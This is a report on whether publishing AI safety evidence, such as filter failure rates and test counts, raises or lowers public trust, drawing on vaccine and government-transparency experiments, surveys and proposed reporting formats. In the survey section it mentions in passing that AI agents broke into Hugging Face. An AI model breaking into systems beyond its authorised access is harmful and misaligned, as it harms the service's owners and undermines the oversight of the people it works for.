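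The extra work should be modest for companies that already write confidential quarterly summaries for California. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers publish these summaries with sensitive passages removed. The state would have the originals, so it could check what each company had left out.

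## Whether publication makes the public trust safety measures more

Publishing safety evidence sometimes makes the public trust a new technology less, although supporters of disclosure laws often argue that it will increase trust. Lower trust can be a good outcome. For example, parents who learn that an alert system misses many emergencies should trust it less, because otherwise they may stop watching for signs of trouble themselves.

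### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people have towards a company or product, and trustworthiness is whether the company or product deserves it. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), the philosopher Onora O'Neill writes that it would be foolish to aim simply for more trust in institutions, and that people need well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust. Bernie Madoff's victims, for example, misplaced their trust when they gave him billions of dollars. In Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argues that an audit is not worth having if it encourages trust in the untrustworthy.

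Suppose one company sells a good filter and another sells a bad one, and 60% of people trust each of them. Both companies then publish their test results.

| | Trust the good filter | Trust the bad filter | Average trust | Average share who judge correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| After publication | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

A poll that measured only trust in AI filters would show a 10-point fall, even though people had become much better at telling the two apart.

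O'Neill judges trustworthiness by honesty, competence and reliability. A company that publishes a bad failure rate gives people a reason to think it more honest but less competent. A survey with a single question about trust could miss both changes if they cancelled out.

### Being open about vaccines

The largest experiments on openness and trust concern vaccines. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) compared vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine with specific ones that were either favourable or unfavourable. The preregistered experiments used representative samples totalling more than 13,000 people, half of them American and half Danish.

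In research led by Michael Bang Petersen, specific unfavourable information about a vaccine made people less willing to be vaccinated but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Petersen argues that hesitancy caused by openness is at least based on reasons. A doctor has much more to discuss with a patient who has read about the risk of blood clots than with one who suspects a cover-up.

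Petersen also said that openness "ensures long-term trust", which is more than an experiment with a single message can show. With 2,000 people in each group, researchers can detect a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so a statistically reliable gain in trust could still be small.

British researchers compared persuasive messages with balanced ones in two randomised trials, according to a summary by The Communication Initiative. The balanced messages gave risks as well as benefits, described the quality of the evidence and corrected common misunderstandings. The first trial tested messages about a vaccine on 2,928 adults in April 2021. People found the balanced message no less trustworthy than the persuasive one, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Persuasive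 messages may therefore be the wrong choice for officials trying to win over sceptics.

Stressing uncertainty can also mislead people. In 2025 the CDC, the US public health agency, stopped saying that vaccines don't cause autism and began saying that a link could not be ruled out. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans were shown the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the agency less. They were wrong to think vaccines were riskier, because the evidence against a link is strong, but their loss of trust in the agency is easier to defend because it had just misled them.

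The researchers don't regard this as an argument against openness, but they want officials to describe uncertainty in proportion to the evidence. A developer whose filter blocked all 5,000 requests in a test could truthfully say that it can't rule out failures. It would be just as honest, and much more informative, to say that by the rule of three the filter probably misses fewer than 0.06% of requests like those.

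### Being open about government

Experiments on government openness are less encouraging. In *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) studied 381 Dutch and 279 South Korean students. Some saw websites about a government policy on air pollution (in the Netherlands) or identity theft (in South Korea), and the rest saw none. All then rated the government's competence, honesty and benevolence on five-point scales.

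| What the website showed | Perceived competence, Dutch students | Perceived competence, Korean students |
|---|---|---|
| A complete account of how officials made a decision | No significant change | Down 0.93 |
| The policy's good and bad sides | No significant change | Down 0.4 |
| Bad results | No significant change | Down 1.06 |
| Good results | No significant change | No significant change |

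Students who learn that a policy isn't working have good reason to doubt the government's competence, so the third row doesn't necessarily show that openness failed. The first two rows are more worrying for supporters of publication. Openness also didn't significantly improve the government's reputation for honesty in either country, which seems to conflict with the vaccine experiments.

The studies may not conflict, because they compared openness with different things. Petersen and colleagues compared it with vague reassurance, while the students in the control groups had read nothing. Openness could easily build more trust than vague reassurance but no more than saying nothing. If so, a company that already advertises its filter as "95% effective" has more to gain by publishing the evidence than one that has never mentioned its filter.

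The Korean results are also uncertain, because the published statistics imply that some comparisons involved only about 50 people, too few to reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. As with small drug trials, the effects that reach significance in such a study are probably exaggerated. The researchers attribute the difference between the countries partly to culture, but the topics and the level of government also differed.

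Another of their explanations is that Dutch people are used to open government and a critical press, so one more report doesn't change their minds. This would help the case for publication, because disclosures would do less damage as people got used to them, though the first developer to publish its failures would lose the most trust.

Some people argue that publication reassures even those who never read the results, because they know that somebody could check. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin expected a similar effect in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, which tested whether awareness of freedom-of-information rights makes Americans trust government agencies more. In two survey experiments, it mostly made no difference and sometimes slightly reduced trust. They cite earlier studies, including Jenny de Fine Licht's 2011 article on openness in decision-making, "Do We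 Really Want to Know?", as evidence that the benefits of transparency are limited at best.

### An experiment on AI safeguards

Research on people's reactions to AI disclosures has focused on whether they can use them. In the study for *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary people wrote an email recommending or rejecting an AI system, using either a short card or a full report about it. All three groups preferred the card, but knowing the field evidently still gave people an advantage. With the card, compliance experts' emails received an average rating of 3.59 and developers' 3.53, compared with 2.92 for ordinary people's.

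The card experiment measured the quality of people's work and their preferences, but not their trust. An experiment on trust in safeguards would need to include both good and bad ones. Researchers could tell half of the participants about a filter that works and the other half about one that doesn't. Within each half, some people would read the company's reassuring summary and others would read the error rates and the number of tests. Publication would have succeeded if the gap in trust between the good filter and the bad one was wider among people who read the test data than among those who read the summary, even if their average trust was lower.

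Researchers would need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that widened by 10 percentage points. That is only slightly more than took part in the first British vaccine trial. An AI company or a regulator could easily afford a study of this size, and should probably run one before claiming that its disclosures build trust.

### What people say would make them trust AI

In a Pew Research Center survey conducted in 2024 and published in April 2025, about six in ten American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. A similar share doubted that the government would regulate it effectively. Pew conducted the survey well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so opinion may have changed.

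In a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, also published in 2025, about four in five people said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if assurances such as human oversight and independent verification were in place. These answers show what people approve of but are weak evidence of what would change their minds, and the freedom-of-information experiments give reason to doubt that people can predict well what would make them more trusting.

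*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, reports that people who are more familiar with AI tend to trust it more. This correlation does not show that familiarity increases trust, because people who trust AI are also more likely to use it and become familiar with it. The review adds that Nordic governments prioritize communication and transparency in their AI policies, and that how much this improves public perceptions depends on the context.

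People's complaints may be more useful than their predictions. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. About 35% said that the way scientists and politicians had communicated made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these 265 people, 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, while 61% felt that important information was missing. They may have been giving respectable reasons for doubts they already had, but the result fits O'Neill's argument that published material is often inaccessible or unintelligible to people with less time or knowledge.

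### People who read reports for everyone else

Very few parents will read a system card before giving a child a chatbot. Most are more likely to hear about the chatbot's safeguards from a journalist, a teacher or a child safety group. Publication therefore affects most people through professionals and watchdogs, whose needs differ.

| Reader | What the reader wants to know | What the publication should include |
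|---|---|---|
| Journalist | Whether the safeguard is better than last year's or a competitor's | The number of failures and tests, and the same measure for earlier versions |
| Doctor or teacher | When it is likely to fail, and what to do then | Error rates for different users and situations |
| Watchdog or academic | Whether the company's claim is true | The method, the data, a list of what is missing, and permission to run other tests |

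*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 71 described some measure for reducing AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was meant to reduce, and nobody can tell whether a measure is adequate without knowing that.

Intermediaries also introduce errors. Petersen and colleagues wrote in their abstract that vague communication does not increase acceptance of vaccines. In a press release, republished by SciTechDaily as *It Is Crucial to Talk Openly About Vaccine Side Effects* (2021), their university made the stronger claim that vague communication lowers acceptance. One reason for journalists to link to the original figures is that readers can then catch such errors.

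Publication can also make products safer without anyone trusting them more. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) gives two examples. Injuries at US mines fell after owners had to report their safety records in financial filings, and AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit made the gaps public. The mines' safety records were already public elsewhere, but in a 2017 study, Hans Christensen and colleagues estimated that including them in financial reports reduced injuries by about 13%. The most likely reason is that investors and managers, who could put pressure on the mines, saw figures they had previously overlooked.

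### What candour can cost

A company that looks harder for its failures will usually report more of them. Suppose a company's chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers in one year, and the company detects 20 of them. The next year it halves the number of dangerous answers and improves its monitoring. If it now detects more than 40% of them, it will have more failures to report than the year before.

| | Dangerous answers | Share detected | Dangerous answers reported |
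|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Second year | 50 | 80% | 40 |

A newspaper could accurately report that known failures had doubled, and readers could conclude that failures had become more common even if the company had only become better at detecting them. To prevent this misunderstanding, the company could estimate what share of failures it detects each year, for example by planting known cases and counting how many its monitors find. But this explanation is too long to fit in a headline alongside the accusation.

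Critics can also quote the worst sentence in a long report, a risk that companies avoid by publishing nothing. When Anthropic disclosed that its filters had not covered its contractors, it drew criticism that no competitor faced. Saeri and colleagues argue that companies that disclose AI risks gain little credit and may invite criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers who explain how they use their models internally can earn more trust than those who say nothing. Neither group measured these effects, and both could be right about different audiences. An insurer that reads the full report may reward a company for its candor, while customers who see only the headline may leave.

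The most serious objection to publication is that it may lead people to give up a safeguard that helps them. Suppose 500 families with a teenager in serious danger use an alert system that detects 60% of such cases, so 300 parents get an alert. After reading that the system misses 40%, 100 of these families turn it off, and only 240 parents get an alert. Publication still does more good than harm if the 500 families become more watchful and notice more than 60 additional cases themselves. Research is needed to find out whether they would, and the answer will differ between safeguards. Parents can watch a child more closely, but someone who refuses a vaccine for fear of blood clots can't replace its protection by being careful about clots.

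This objection is strongest when a safeguard works well and people can refuse it. It doesn't apply to a filter against weapons misuse, because users can't switch it off. It supports secrecy only if secrecy maintains people's confidence, and vague reassurance failed to do that in the vaccine experiments.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, quoted in Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance*, O'Neill also objects that people who know everything they write will become public may "massage the truth" and produce bland, uninformative reports. An engineer who expects her safety review to appear in a newspaper may leave out her doubts. This is a good argument for letting staff write candid internal documents that only reviewers see. It is less persuasive against publishing counts of failures, especially if the company must declare beforehand what it will count.

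### Reporting in a common format

If all developers had to publish the same figures on the same date, a developer that reported failures would no longer be unusual. Journalists could compare developers, and any that left out a figure would attract attention.

Suppose testers get 40 harmful answers in 2,000 attempts against one developer's filter, and none in 50 attempts against another's. The first developer looks worse if both report only the number of harmful answers, even though it did more testing. If the format also requires the number of attempts, readers can work out that the second filter could be missing up to 6% of harmful requests, compared with about 2% for the first.

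Saeri and colleagues propose a format with three parts. All large companies would report on a few common risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each company would also report on the risks its industry is most vulnerable to, and on those it is responsible for because of its role in developing or using AI. A bank that uses AI would therefore have to report on fraud and on the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. The researchers also want every company to say which safeguard addresses which risk.

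Climate reporting is one proposed model for publishing safety evidence. Companies at first described their emissions however they liked. An international task force recommended a common framework in 2017, and governments later made reporting compulsory. When Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% compared with similar firms elsewhere in Europe.

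A format can also produce uniform but empty reports. Reviewers found the first reports to the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international scheme, vague and hard to compare. The format was revised in May 2026 to ask more structured questions, but a company can still complete it without naming any risk it faces. Annual reports to American investors can also leave out important risks. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in these reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Disclosure can evidently become normal within two years, but these reports cover risks to investors, who may lose nothing when a product harms somebody else.

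Results reported on identical forms still won't be comparable if each company designs its own test. A developer could report more attempts and fewer failures by hiring less skilled attackers. The comparison would be much fairer if the same outside team attacked every product, or at least graded how difficult each company's test was.

Watchdogs can also give companies a reason to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies partly on whether they report the adversarial tests they used to decide that a model was fit for release. This indicator gives credit for publishing the tests rather than for passing them, so an open company with a mediocre filter can score higher than a secretive company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly gave OpenAI 75% for its commitments to tell the public about risks, more than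 double any company's overall score. Such ratings need a separate score for how well the safeguards work, or the public may mistake openness for safety.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a developer could keep the right to block publication of an outside review's findings, as long as the public learns the review's purpose and dates.
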